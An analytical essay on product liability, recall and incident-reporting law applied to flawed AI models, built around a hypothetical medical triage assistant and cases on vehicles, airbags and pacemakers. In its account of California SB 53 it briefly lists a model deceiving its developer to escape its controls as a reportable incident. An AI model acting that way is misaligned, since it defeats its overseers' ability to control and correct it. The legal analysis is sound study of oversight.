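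A "substantial modification" has further consequences, and product safety rules may define what counts as one for a particular product. Where they set no threshold, the change must both alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or raise the level of risk. Correcting the name of one drug is very unlikely to qualify, but extending the assistant from adults to infants without having planned for it probably would.

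The law treats a substantially modified product as newly supplied. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after a product reaches the market, and a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, which helps injured people. If a deployer makes such a modification outside the developer's control, for instance by retraining the model on its own records, and then puts the result into use, the deployer counts as a manufacturer too. The Directive doesn't specify how much the failures of one version prove about the next, so courts will have to decide that on the evidence.

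In the US, a company normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, it can instead agree on a "predetermined change control plan" with the FDA in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and what results they must achieve, and it assesses their risks and benefits. The company can then release updates that meet the plan's conditions without a new application. The EU AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk systems that keep learning. Changes that the provider set out in its initial assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

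Such plans work best when the company knows what an update will change. A plan could allow the triage assistant to learn new drug names if it still passes a fixed set of tests. But the company that makes a medical product may buy its language model from a developer that updates it for millions of other users, and those updates may have effects the plan doesn't cover. The company would have to insist on a fixed version and test each replacement before switching. The plan would also be a sensible place to record which failure counts carry over after each kind of update.

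### Should a repair end liability?

A repair prevents future injuries but does not help the people the flaw has already harmed. If it ended liability for their injuries, a developer could release a poorly tested model and fix flaws as complaints came in, while its users bore the losses. A repair shown to work is, however, a good reason to lift a restriction such as California's.

Companies may hesitate to repair a product if injured people can use the repair against them in court. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence is meant to remove that fear. It bars claimants from using evidence of measures the company took after the injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The court may admit that evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible when the company denies it.

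If an update corrects the drug name on 10 March, Rule 407 therefore stops a patient whom the assistant misdirected on 3 March from using the update as proof of a defect. It wouldn't stop a patient who suffered the same error on 17 March, at a clinic still running the old version, because the update came before that injury. EU law is less protective of defendants. Courts there consider a recall when deciding whether a product was defective, although the existence of a better version isn't enough on its own to prove a defect.

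California's supreme court doubted that manufacturers needed such protection. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), it let the jury hear that a vehicle's maker had later switched from an aluminium gearbox to an iron one. The court reasoned that a mass producer would not forgo an improvement and risk many more lawsuits just to keep evidence of the change out of an earlier case.

Whether that reasoning holds depends on how many people the flaw has already injured and how many it will injure if it remains. Suppose the misread drug name has harmed 12 patients, each with a 30% chance of winning $500,000, and evidence of a repair would raise that chance to 50%. The repair would add $1.2 million to the expected damages. If the flaw injures four more patients a month, waiting adds $600,000 a month, so even a developer that cares only about money would lose by waiting more than two months.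 But suppose the flaw has harmed 60 patients and now harms only one more every two months, because doctors have almost stopped prescribing the drug. The damages added by waiting would then take nearly seven years to exceed those added by the repair.

Developers of widely used models will usually be in the first position, because an uncorrected flaw keeps reaching new users and an update costs much less than replacing thousands of gearboxes. A developer that knowingly leaves a dangerous flaw in place also risks punitive damages in many American states.

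Nothing in Waymo's conduct suggests that it delayed repairs for fear of liability. It restricted freeway driving the day after the May entries, and it had finished its updates for school buses and police hand signals before it filed those recalls. But Waymo owns and operates the cars, so it pays directly for a crash and can lose its permit. A developer whose model gives advice through 400 clinics may find out about injuries later and face less pressure to act.

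Liability may discourage openness more than it delays repairs. Many American courts apply Rule 407 to the repair but not to a company's investigation of what went wrong, so a frank internal report can be shown to a jury. A cautious developer might therefore correct the drug name overnight and tell nobody. Every copy would then read the name correctly, but patients whom the assistant had wrongly told to wait could still be at home, and their clinics would have no reason to call them.

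## When do regulators act on a pattern of failures?

Clinics will learn that a developer has quietly fixed a model overnight only if the developer tells them or a rule requires it to report the errors. Several rules already require action after a pattern of failures, and others require a report of each serious failure. The main difference between these rules is what someone has to count.

Suppose a triage assistant makes 12 serious errors in one month, when its developer predicted 5. Seven of the patients were taking a blood thinner whose name the assistant misreads, and the other five cases have nothing in common. If errors were independent and the prediction were right, a month this bad would happen about once in 15 years.

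### Broken wheels

American law does not set a number of failures that triggers a vehicle recall. A manufacturer that learns of a safety-related defect must notify the owners and repair it free of charge. If it refuses, NHTSA can order a recall and ask a court to enforce the order. But the statute barely explains what a defect is. For that, NHTSA still relies on a 1975 decision by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, usually called the *Wheels* case.

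General Motors (GM) fitted about 200,000 pickup trucks from the 1960 to 1965 model years with a total of 810,000 optional three-piece wheels. In 1968 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote to the government about an injury caused by the failure of one of these wheels, and NHTSA's predecessor began to investigate. GM's records listed 53 failures. The company blamed owners who overloaded their trucks. It sent out warnings and offered new wheels for the estimated 50,000 trucks that carried campers or other special bodies.

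The regulator then found 98 failures on ordinary trucks as well, and in November 1970 it ordered GM to notify the remaining owners of a defect. GM refused and the government sued. The government submitted statements from 160 owners who reported 436 failed wheels. A statistician estimated that it could have gathered 707 statements reporting 1,503 failures by contacting every owner it knew of.

The appeals court held that a vehicle or part is defective if it suffers "a significant number of failures in normal operation", and that normal operation includes misuse the maker could reasonably foresee, such as some overloading. It rejected the trial court's view that a large number of failures proved a defect whatever their cause, and GM's argument that only failures within the load limits in its manual should count. Parts that simply wear out, like tyres and brake linings, are not defective. If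 a part is supposed to last as long as the vehicle, the government has to show only that enough of them failed. The maker must then prove that gross and unforeseeable abuse caused the failures.

A footnote defines a "significant" number of failures as more than a trivial number. Whether a number is significant depends on the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts and how important the part is to the vehicle's safety. The failures don't have to be a large share of production. GM never denied that the 436 reported failures, about one wheel in 1,900, were significant.

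The court counted wheels rather than trucks, although the owners reported nearly three failures each on average. Several failures on one truck could mean that the owner habitually overloaded it. Some of the statements described heavy overloading, so the court sent the case back for trial. GM would still have had a difficult defence. A plate on every truck gave a maximum weight of 7,500 pounds, but the limit with these wheels was at most 6,700, and many dealers had told buyers that the trucks could carry large campers.

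A developer would face the same difficulty if it blamed the triage assistant's errors on patients describing their symptoms badly, because patients often do. It might still be able to narrow the finding. The D.C. Circuit noted that police cars are used more heavily than family cars, so a part that fails in police cars may not be defective in family cars. If the assistant's errors occurred only in clinics where it couldn't look up medical records, a regulator could restrict it in those clinics alone.

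### Skidding cars

The government had far more reports in the next important case, *United States v. General Motors Corp*, but it lost in the US District Court for the District of Columbia in 1987. According to the court's opinion, GM built roughly a million 1980 X-cars. NHTSA alleged that their rear wheels locked too early during braking, which could make the car spin.

The trial took 113 days in court. Twelve drivers testified, another 41 gave sworn statements beforehand, and NHTSA said it had received more than 4,000 complaints that it was ready to classify as probable cases. It also had GM documents showing that test drivers had reported locked wheels before production began, and that a task force had recommended going ahead on schedule with some changes to the brakes.

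GM won, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the judgment in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988). Unlike a broken wheel, a skid may not be a failure. Cars also skid because the road is wet, the tyres are worn or the driver brakes too hard, and the driver can't reliably tell the cause. The government had to show that failures had occurred, "not merely that consumers had complained".

Publicity had also inflated the number of complaints. In January 1983 NHTSA gave television networks a film of a GM X-car spinning out of control, which an estimated 53 million people saw. In the next two weeks, NHTSA and GM received more reports than in the previous three and a half years. Of the sampled complaints that NHTSA thought consistent with the defect, 91% mentioned the publicity. Before the broadcast there had been 124 complaints about the 611,651 cars that GM hadn't already recalled, or about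 one per 4,900 cars. NHTSA had closed investigations of other models with similar complaint rates without finding a defect.

The trial judge was persuaded most by brake tests that GM and NHTSA ran, in which 302 X-cars did no worse than 528 similar cars. Nobody could reproduce the skids the drivers had described. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the complaints had obliged GM to produce evidence of other causes, but NHTSA still had to persuade the court that the cars had a defect. The court added that complaints alone might be enough in another case.

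A missed heart attack is more like a skid, because good doctors and nurses miss some too. Twelve serious errors therefore prove little until someone compares them with the predicted number or with the record of other triage services. A misread drug name is more like a broken wheel, because a working assistant shouldn't misread one at all. An AI regulator can also replay the failed consultations, an advantage NHTSA lacked. But publicity would cause it the same problem, because if a newspaper reported the blood thinner error, clinics would go back through old cases and report more of them.

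### Seven ruptures among 51 million inflators

NHTSA's proposal to recall certain airbag inflators, which fill the bag with gas during a crash, shows how few failures a regulator may consider enough to justify a recall. Its decision, published in the Federal Register (2024), covers about 51 million inflators made from 2000 to 2018 by ARC Automotive and, under licence, by Delphi, and used by 13 carmakers. Seven of these inflators had burst in crashes in the United States and thrown metal fragments at the people inside the cars, killing one person and injuring at least seven. Another four had burst abroad, and at least 23 had burst in factory tests in ways that resembled the American cases.

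NHTSA blamed the welding process. The maker joins two parts of the inflator by spinning one against the other until the metal melts, which can leave loose debris inside. If debris blocks the only exit for the gas, the pressure rises until the inflator bursts. The process can also produce a weak weld that gives way.

In May 2023, ARC Automotive refused to recall the inflators. It attributed the seven ruptures to random, one-off manufacturing errors that carmakers had already addressed by recalling the affected batches (ARC Automotive, 2023). GM objected, in comments quoted by WardsAuto, that two companies had made these inflators over nearly two decades, on different assembly lines and with different processes. NHTSA was nonetheless alleging a common defect that it "cannot conclusively identify". GM also said the evidence suggested that welding debris had not caused at least four of the seven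 ruptures.

The two sides also divided the seven ruptures by different numbers. ARC used all the inflators it and Delphi had made, which gives about one rupture in 7.3 million. NHTSA replied that an inflator can burst only when the airbag deploys. It estimated 1,349,802 deployments by 2023, or one rupture for every 192,829. NHTSA's choice is better, just as it would be better to count the triage assistant's errors per consultation than per computer. But its figure is rough. A year earlier it had estimated about 2.6 million deployments, which would halve the rate, and with only seven ruptures the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1 in 94,000 and 1 in 480,000.

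Some opponents of the recall relied on a test of 918 inflators from salvage yards, none of which burst. NHTSA objected that most of them dated from 2001 to 2004. The sample was also much too small, because at NHTSA's estimated rate there was about a 1 in 210 chance that any of the 918 would burst.

Seven inflator ruptures are enough to show that something was wrong, because sound inflators almost never rupture. Apart from ruptures of inflators made by ARC and by Takata, whose exploding inflators had already led to enormous recalls, NHTSA knew of only one in the United States, and the carmaker later recalled that type of inflator. The legal threshold for an unreasonable risk is also low when the harm is severe. In a 1977 case about engine fires, the D.C. Circuit held that even a negligible number of expected accidents could be unreasonable.

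It is harder to show that all 51 million inflators share the defect. NHTSA pointed out that carmakers had recalled one batch after another, usually a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles, and that inflators from other batches had kept bursting. From 2017 ARC used a camera to check for debris inside each new inflator, and by March 2023 it had rejected 195,166 of them. NHTSA knew of no ruptures among those that had passed. ARC had also reproduced the failure in 4 of 50 test deployments. But one of the seven inflators had broken differently from the rest, apparently because of a weak weld. NHTSA counted blocked exits and weak welds as one defect because both came from the same welding process, which is a much looser shared cause than a misread drug name. NHTSA's best argument was that nobody had found a smaller group of inflators that accounted for all the ruptures.

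The courts have not had to settle the matter because NHTSA paused the recall in December 2024 (Fortune, 2024). The agency wanted more time to investigate the engineering, according to *No Recall of 50 Million ARC Airbag Inflators, For Now*. Its investigation had already lasted more than nine years.

Copies of one version of an AI model share their weights, so much of this argument would not arise over them. Cost would also be less of an obstacle. Carmakers resisted replacing tens of millions of parts to prevent ruptures that had occurred about once every two years, but an AI developer would only have to issue an update.

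NHTSA has also acted against a different inflator, marked DTN60DB, which repairers had installed in used cars to replace the original part. Daily Voice's *11 Killed By Banned Air Bag Inflators, Feds Say* (2026) reports that NHTSA banned it in 2026 and had linked it to 11 deaths by September. NHTSA also issued a separate initial decision in 2026, apparently about the same inflators, that cites twelve ruptures. It is hard to know how many cars contain one because repair shops installed them, but the deaths are enough to show that the inflator is defective, even without an exact failure rate. A recall needs someone to carry it out, however, and in July 2026 the government still hadn't established who made the inflators, according to Chemello (2026), in *The U.S. Government Still Has No Idea Who's Making Deadly Aftermarket Airbags*. An AI model whose weights anyone can download presents a similar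 problem, because the developer can't update the copies that others run.

### Lawsuits, trends and incidents

Under section 37 of the US Consumer Product Safety Act, a manufacturer must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) when three lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries from one model of product end, within a two-year period, in a settlement or a judgment for the person suing. The report is due within 30 days of the third. The two-year periods have fixed dates. The first began in January 1991 and the current one ends on 31 December 2026, so two settlements that December and two more in January would not require a report.

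Cases the manufacturer wins don't count, and neither do claims it settles before anyone files a lawsuit. Products count as different models if they differ in design, warnings or other features that could affect safety, so a large software update might start a new count. With few exceptions, the CPSC must keep these reports confidential. Separately, a company must report within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a defect which could create a substantial hazard, whether or not anyone has sued.

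The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021, comes closest to the statistical tests for a raised failure rate. Article 88 requires manufacturers to report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of certain incidents if it could significantly affect the balance between the device's risks and benefits. They must compare the incidents with the frequency or severity they stated in advance for a given period. Manufacturers choose the statistical method and the length of the period, and record both in their plan for monitoring the device.

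However, Article 88 covers only expected side effects and incidents that are not serious. Article 87 requires a separate report for almost every serious incident, including one that might have led to death or a serious decline in health but didn't. The manufacturer normally has 15 days to report, but only 10 if someone has died or their health has seriously and unexpectedly declined, and 2 if there is a serious threat to public health. When several similar incidents have a known cause, the manufacturer can agree with the authorities to send periodic summaries instead.

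Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives providers of high-risk AI systems similar deadlines. They must report an incident that has led to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Unlike the device rules, Article 73 doesn't cover near misses. The duty applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it begins when the postponed high-risk rules take effect. A provider must then investigate the incident, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A developer that corrected the drug name overnight without keeping the old version could break this rule.

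Article 73 gives the provider only two days to report a "widespread infringement", which can mean the same unlawful practice by one operator in at least three member states at once. This applies only if the conduct breaks EU law that protects people's interests, which a flaw in a model doesn't necessarily do.

The AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, mainly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines of 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories also agree to analyse the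 root cause and to include in their reports related patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses. They may combine similar incidents in one report.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds of incident: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape its controls. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single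 incident in which the model does one of a few specified things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon.

| Trigger | What is counted | Denominator | Deadline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle recall | Failures in normal operation; other evidence of a defect also counts | None fixed | 5 working days after the maker determines that there is a safety defect | Notice to owners and free repair |
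| US consumer product lawsuits | Three settled or lost lawsuits over one model in a fixed two-year period | None | 30 days after the third | Confidential report to the CPSC |
| EU device trends | Significant increase in non-serious incidents or expected side effects | Frequency or severity stated in advance | No number of days | Report; authorities can require measures |
| EU device incidents | Each serious incident, including near misses | None | 15, 10 or 2 days | Report, investigation and any necessary correction |
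| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Each incident that leads to serious harm | None | 15, 10 or 2 days | Report, investigation and any necessary correction |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Each serious incident involving the model | None | 15, 10, 5 or 2 days under the code | Report to the AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Each critical safety incident | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Report to the state; penalties of up to $1 million for large developers that fail to report |

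### Which rules cover the twelve errors?

In the EU, software that makes recommendations about patients' treatment is generally a medical device. If the assistant were one and the clinics were in the EU, its manufacturer would have to report all 12 errors under Article 87, each to the authority of the country where it happened. With 12 errors in six countries, an authority would typically receive two reports and might not notice that the patients took the same drug. But the Regulation requires the Commission and the member states to search the combined data for patterns, and they could find this one if the reports listed each patient's medicines and the version of the model.

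The trend rule would not apply to the 12 errors, because they are serious, but it might apply to milder effects of the same flaw. If the assistant also gave slightly wrong advice to 60 other patients on the drug, in a month when the manufacturer expected 20 minor errors of all kinds, that would be a significant increase by any reasonable test. The manufacturer would have to report the increase if it could upset the balance of risks and benefits.

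Even if the trend rule covered serious errors, whether a manufacturer had to report them could depend on the statistical method it chose. The chance of 12 or more errors when 5 are expected is 0.5% if they are independent, but 13% if they usually come in groups of four. A manufacturer could therefore argue that its errors tend to share causes, so the month was not unusual and it had nothing to report. That might be right about the long-run error rate, but it would not justify failing to report the problem with the blood thinner.

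The AI Act will add little for this product. When a high-risk system is itself a medical device, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights and leaves injuries to the device rules. If the underlying model is general-purpose and poses systemic risk, its developer may have a separate duty to report errors that caused serious harm and, under the code, to look for their cause. But the clinics deal with the company that sells the triage product, so the developer may not know that anyone was harmed.

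In the United States, neither the consumer product rule nor SB 53 would require a report. Medical devices are not consumer products under the Act, and even for products it covers, three lawsuits would probably take years to end. SB 53 would not apply even if the misread name had killed 60 people, because the law covers only certain kinds of model conduct, and giving bad medical advice is not one of them.

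No court has applied the *Wheels* standard to medical advice from an AI model. If one did, the seven blood thinner errors would probably meet it, because the developer could reproduce them and sound software would not make them. The other five errors would not meet it, since the developer had predicted five in a normal month.

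## Is a model defective because of one accident or its whole record?

Recalls and reports to regulators don't compensate anyone, so a patient on the blood thinner whom the triage assistant told to wait will usually have to sue. A product liability claim requires a defect. Her lawyers will describe one consultation, in which a competent nurse would have sent her to hospital. The developer's lawyers will describe all 250,000 consultations that month, and they may be able to show that nurses would have made more serious errors than the assistant did. Both sides can be right, so the outcome depends on whether the court compares the assistant with nurses on that one consultation or on all of them.

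Most of the legal debate on this question concerns driverless cars, whose makers can also cite a good average safety record after an accident that looks inexcusable.

### What a careful human would have done

Courts ordinarily judge a driver by whether a reasonably careful person would have avoided the accident, and they could judge a machine the same way. *Liability for Robots* similarly argues that robot accidents belong under fault-based liability rather than product liability, because a robot replaces the decisions of a reasonable person and is no longer a tool in someone's hands.

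A claimant might not have to find the faulty line of code. In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey (2020) points to an old negligence rule, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a court infer fault from the accident. Casey argues that this inference is easier with the detailed logs that modern machines keep. In the triage case, the transcript would show that the patient named her drug and described a symptom that is urgent for anyone taking that drug.

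Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, calls the "human driver test" inadequate in *Robot Liability* (2018). Algorithms do better than people in many ways, but the accidents they still cause are ones that people can avoid. In *The Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Wagner gives the example of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that the driver is supposed to supervise. In June 2022 NHTSA ordered an investigation of 830,000 Teslas because cars on Autopilot kept hitting emergency vehicles stopped at earlier accidents. A human driver would have seen the obstacle eight seconds before impact.

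Under the human test, each of those crashes counts against the software. But software doesn't drink or speed, and Wagner expects driving algorithms to prevent far more accidents than they cause. Halving road deaths would save about 1,300 lives a year in Germany and 21,500 in the United States. A court that considers only the accident before it ignores the accidents the software prevented.

Judging the machine as if it were a person also leads to odd distinctions. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), imagines a model telling a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the model made up the answer, it resembles a careless professional. If it took the answer from a database its developer supplied, the court would have to decide whether the model should have trusted its developer. The user is just as ill in both cases, and Ramakrishnan finds it absurd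 that the developer might escape liability because its model behaved sensibly. The misread drug name could likewise come from the assistant's weights or from a faulty drug list, and in either case it is better to ask what the developer did to prevent the error.

### The record of the whole fleet

Wagner would have courts consider whether all the machines run by one algorithm, taken together, cause an unreasonable number of accidents. This test suits copies of one model because the developer chooses a single set of weights for all patients in all clinics, rather than deciding how to treat each patient.

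It is difficult to decide what error rate is unreasonable. Courts could compare algorithms with one another, but Wagner saw that this would make every product except the safest one defective. Chance would also make equally safe products appear different. Suppose ten companies sell triage assistants that all have a true rate of 2 serious errors per 100,000 consultations, and each assistant handles a million consultations. Each would make 20 errors on average, but the luckiest of the ten would probably make 13 or 14 and the unluckiest about 27. A court that took the best record as its standard would find nine products defective even though they were as safe as the tenth. Even if the differences were real, a company could become liable as soon as a rival released something better. Ranking the assistants by missed emergencies alone would also favour one that sent every patient to hospital.

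Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, avoids the ranking by using a fixed threshold. He argued in 2017 that the operating system is in effect a single driver for the whole fleet, so courts should evaluate its driving by the fleet's data and not by the circumstances of one crash. NYU Law's *Rules of the Road* explains that each car shares what it learns with the others. Under his proposal, the manufacturer meets its duty to design the system reasonably safely if testing before launch sufficiently shows that the fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles.

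That alone doesn't free the manufacturer from liability. It must also warn buyers about the remaining crash risk, which it can do by telling them the annual premium that insurers have calculated from the fleet's data. It is still liable, without proof of fault, if the hardware breaks or a programming error makes the operating system malfunction, and, with some qualification, if a hacker takes control. It is also liable if it designs the car to protect its customers at the expense of bystanders. Geistfeld wants NHTSA to turn the testing and disclosure duties into federal regulations, so that manufacturers face the same requirements in every state.

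The threshold would be easy to apply to the triage assistant if someone knew how often nurses err. If nurses make 10 serious errors per 100,000 consultations, an assistant with 2 errors passes comfortably, but if nurses make 3, the same assistant fails. The warning is less useful here because a patient doesn't buy the assistant, and someone on the blood thinner couldn't learn from an average premium that her own risk is much higher.

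A bigger problem is that Geistfeld's threshold protects developers only when the system is "fully functioning". A malfunction in hand-written code is fairly easy to recognise, because the code does something its author didn't intend. But when the assistant misreads a drug name, every copy does exactly what its weights make it do. A good record would protect the developer if a court treated the error as part of the assistant's normal performance, but the developer would be liable if the court called it a malfunction. Much of the dispute over learned models would therefore be about what counts as a malfunction, rather than about average performance.

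Judging a model by its whole record also gives companies a reason to keep accidents off that record. The Tesla investigation covered this problem too, because Autopilot had handed control back to the driver in the last second before impact. Wagner suspects that if the handover was deliberate, it was meant to make the driver appear to have caused the crash. A regulator would need its own rule for when to attribute a crash to the software.

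### Waymo's 270 million miles

Waymo's cars have no driver to blame, and their record is far larger than any available when Geistfeld wrote. According to Waymo's own analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. By this measure, they are between five and six times as safe, well beyond Geistfeld's threshold, and the evidence comes from real roads rather than pre-launch tests.

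In its published comparisons, Waymo has counted crashes in which someone was hurt, regardless of fault, and compared them with an estimated rate for human drivers in the areas where it operates. The human rate is harder to establish because it comes largely from police records, which miss many minor injuries, so Waymo has adjusted it upwards. Without this adjustment, the 82% reduction would still be about 73% if a third of human injury crashes went unreported.

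Another objection is that the average includes drunk and reckless drivers, while the law expects reasonable care. But even if a careful driver had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than that driver's.

In July 2023 the safety engineer Philip Koopman told a US House committee that no independently vetted data showed that automated driving improved safety (Koopman, 2023). Waymo has since driven many more miles, and there is now evidence of a benefit. Koopman's point about independence is still partly valid, because a company that chooses the comparison also chooses how to adjust it.

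The record provides much weaker evidence about deaths. The US has very roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven, so at that rate one would expect only two or three over Waymo's 270 million. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was less than half the national rate. Waymo's total also combines many versions of the software, which could hide a recent decline in safety.

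A model can have a good injury record and still behave dangerously in ways that haven't yet injured anyone. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes, which could have killed someone, but Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these entries, so they add nothing to a count of injury crashes.

### Good on average, bad for some

Suppose human drivers would injure 100 people over a certain distance, one of them a road worker in a closed lane. A driverless fleet covers the same distance and injures 18 people, three of them road workers. Total injuries have fallen by 82%, but the number of injured road workers has tripled. Road workers may be safer on their way home, but they would have good reason to object if the company answered their claims by citing its lower overall injury rate.

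The average is relevant to whether the fleet should be on the road. It has little to do with whether the company should have corrected the problem with closed lanes, because the alternative there is the same software without the flaw, not a human driver. The corrected software would injure 15 to 17 people instead of 18. The company can keep nearly all the benefit of its cars and still pay for harm that it could have prevented.

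Wagner rejects the human driver test but still wants recognisable patterns of accidents investigated, even when the average record is good. Wagner would have the algorithm improved where this is possible at reasonable cost, and thinks society has to live with the accidents that remain. Families for Safe Streets, a road-safety group, would go further and have regulators intervene more severely as driverless cars accumulate persistent traffic violations, up to suspending or revoking their authorisation, according to Streetsblog SF's *Driverless cars could save tens of thousands of lives* (2026).

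A good overall record is a better defence when the repair would cause more harm than it prevents. Suppose the developer retrains the triage assistant to read the blood thinner's name, and tests show that the new version would prevent four drug errors a month but miss six more strokes. Keeping the old version for now would be reasonable. But the developer should have to produce those tests and justify not sending every patient on the drug to a nurse instead. Such inexpensive workarounds will often exist, even when changing the weights is risky.

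What the developer knew also matters. The model's average performance is most persuasive as a defense against the first patient's claim, because that injury may have revealed a flaw that no sensible test would have found. By the seventh patient, the developer has probably received enough reports to find the shared cause. If it hasn't looked for one, it can't excuse itself by pointing to the quality of the other 250,000 consultations.

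### Risk, utility and an alternative design

American law on design defects allows for both kinds of evidence. When courts weigh a design's risks against its benefits, the claimant commonly must show that a safer alternative was feasible when the company made the product. Advocate Magazine's *Products-liability defects in collision-mitigation systems*, written for claimants' lawyers, describes this burden in cases about cars that failed to avoid a collision.

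California makes it easier for the claimant. Under the jury instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes, the claimant has to prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing her harm. The manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and how likely the potential harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been.

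The jury can use the whole record to estimate how likely the harm was, and the alternative design to focus on the particular flaw. If misreading the name injures four patients a month and each injury costs $500,000, the expected harm is $2 million a month. Adding the name and testing the change might cost $300,000 once. On those figures the design is defective, even if the assistant is five times as safe as a nurse.

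The developer could reply that it didn't know about the misreading when it released the model, so nobody would have thought of the alternative. The patient's best answer would be that the developer should have tested the assistant on every drug its patients were likely to take. That complaint is more about testing than design, and for Ramakrishnan it shows why product liability is an awkward fit. A model's weights are found by an automated process of trial and error, not written by the developer, and a jury that has to imagine "an alternative design" may lose sight of how much testing the developer should have done.

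### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan would therefore base liability for general-purpose models on negligence. A jury would decide whether the developer took reasonable care, and could consider its tests, monitoring and response to complaints together. If seven clinics had reported the misread name and nobody at the developer had opened their messages, the jury could take that into account without having to treat it as a flaw in the model.

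Negligence also covers more situations. Product liability applies only when someone sells or commercially distributes a product, so it wouldn't cover a model that injures an outsider while the developer is using it internally. A federal court in Florida held in 2025 that a chatbot was a product, but Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly settled the question for software. Product liability also grew out of consumer protection, and some courts still give too much weight to what the buyer expected, whereas under negligence a road worker is owed the same care as a passenger.

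Ramakrishnan is sceptical of whole-record tests for general models, because it is hard to say whose record to compare them with. If nearly all competent doctors use one diagnostic model, comparing its error rate with theirs means comparing it largely with itself. If a general assistant runs someone's house and causes a fire that destroys it, no group of people does the same job. Comparing the model with other AI systems is also difficult, because a court would have to decide whether to include models with different architectures, models doing other kinds of work, or products that another company has built around the model.

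These objections are strong for a general-purpose assistant but weaker for a model with one well-defined job. A court can use the triage assistant's predicted failure rate as a baseline without comparing the assistant with nurses or rival products. That rate needn't be the standard of reasonable care, since a developer could protect itself by predicting a high one. But if the clinics relied on the prediction and the true rate was twice as high, the developer has a discrepancy to explain.

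A plaintiff in a negligence case normally has to produce evidence that the developer was careless, which can be expensive. Many of the people who understand the most advanced models have worked for the companies that make them, or depend on those companies for access. Ramakrishnan proposes a remedy similar to Casey's. If a model has clearly malfunctioned, the judge should let the case go to the jury, which should be free to find for the plaintiff without further evidence of carelessness. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had taken reasonable care. A malfunction could mean conduct that would be a serious wrong if a person did it, or that violates a clear expectation of safety.

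Under this rule, a plaintiff would need only one consultation to get a case about the misread drug name before a jury. One consultation would help much less if the assistant had missed a heart attack because the symptoms were unusual, since careful doctors miss some of those too. For such errors the plaintiff would still need the wider record, or evidence about how the developer tested the model.

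The main drawback of relying on negligence is that the first few patients injured may receive nothing if the developer tested thoroughly and had no warning, even though the developer is later liable to others injured by the same flaw. Strict liability would compensate all the injured patients.

### Pacemakers that nobody tested

European law has already dealt with a series of products in which any unit might fail. In *Boston Scientific Medizintechnik* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. The manufacturer had found in quality checks that a part sealing the pacemakers could degrade and drain the battery early, so it recommended replacing them and offered new ones free. Two patients had theirs replaced, and their health insurer sued for the cost of the operations. Nobody could show that either patient's pacemaker had the fault,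 because the hospitals had not kept the old devices for examination.

The Court held that if products of the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may treat any one of them as defective without proof that this particular unit has the fault. It based this on the devices' purpose and their users' vulnerability. Patients are entitled to expect a high level of safety from a device that keeps them alive, and a pacemaker with an abnormal risk of failure does not meet that expectation even if it never fails. The cost of replacing it counted as damage from personal injury, provided that the operation was necessary to overcome the defect. In the defibrillator case, a magnetic switch could stick and prevent treatment, and the national court had to decide whether disabling the switch would have been enough.

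The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive takes up this approach in its preamble, which guides courts in interpreting its articles. The preamble says that people have particularly high safety expectations of some products, such as life-sustaining medical devices. It also says that a court should be able to find a product defective without proof that it is itself defective, if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This is slightly narrower than the 2015 ruling, which did not rely on an earlier court finding that one of the pacemakers was faulty.

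Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable use, any recall, and the needs of the people it is meant for. *All Agents Created Equal?* (2023), which discusses the earlier proposal, highlights two additions that matter for AI: the effects of a product's ability to keep learning after deployment and of other products that people can be expected to use with it. The final text includes both in slightly different words.

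The Directive also deals with part of Wagner's difficulty, since a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. A single accident can be enough for a court to presume a defect, if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. The defendant can rebut that presumption.

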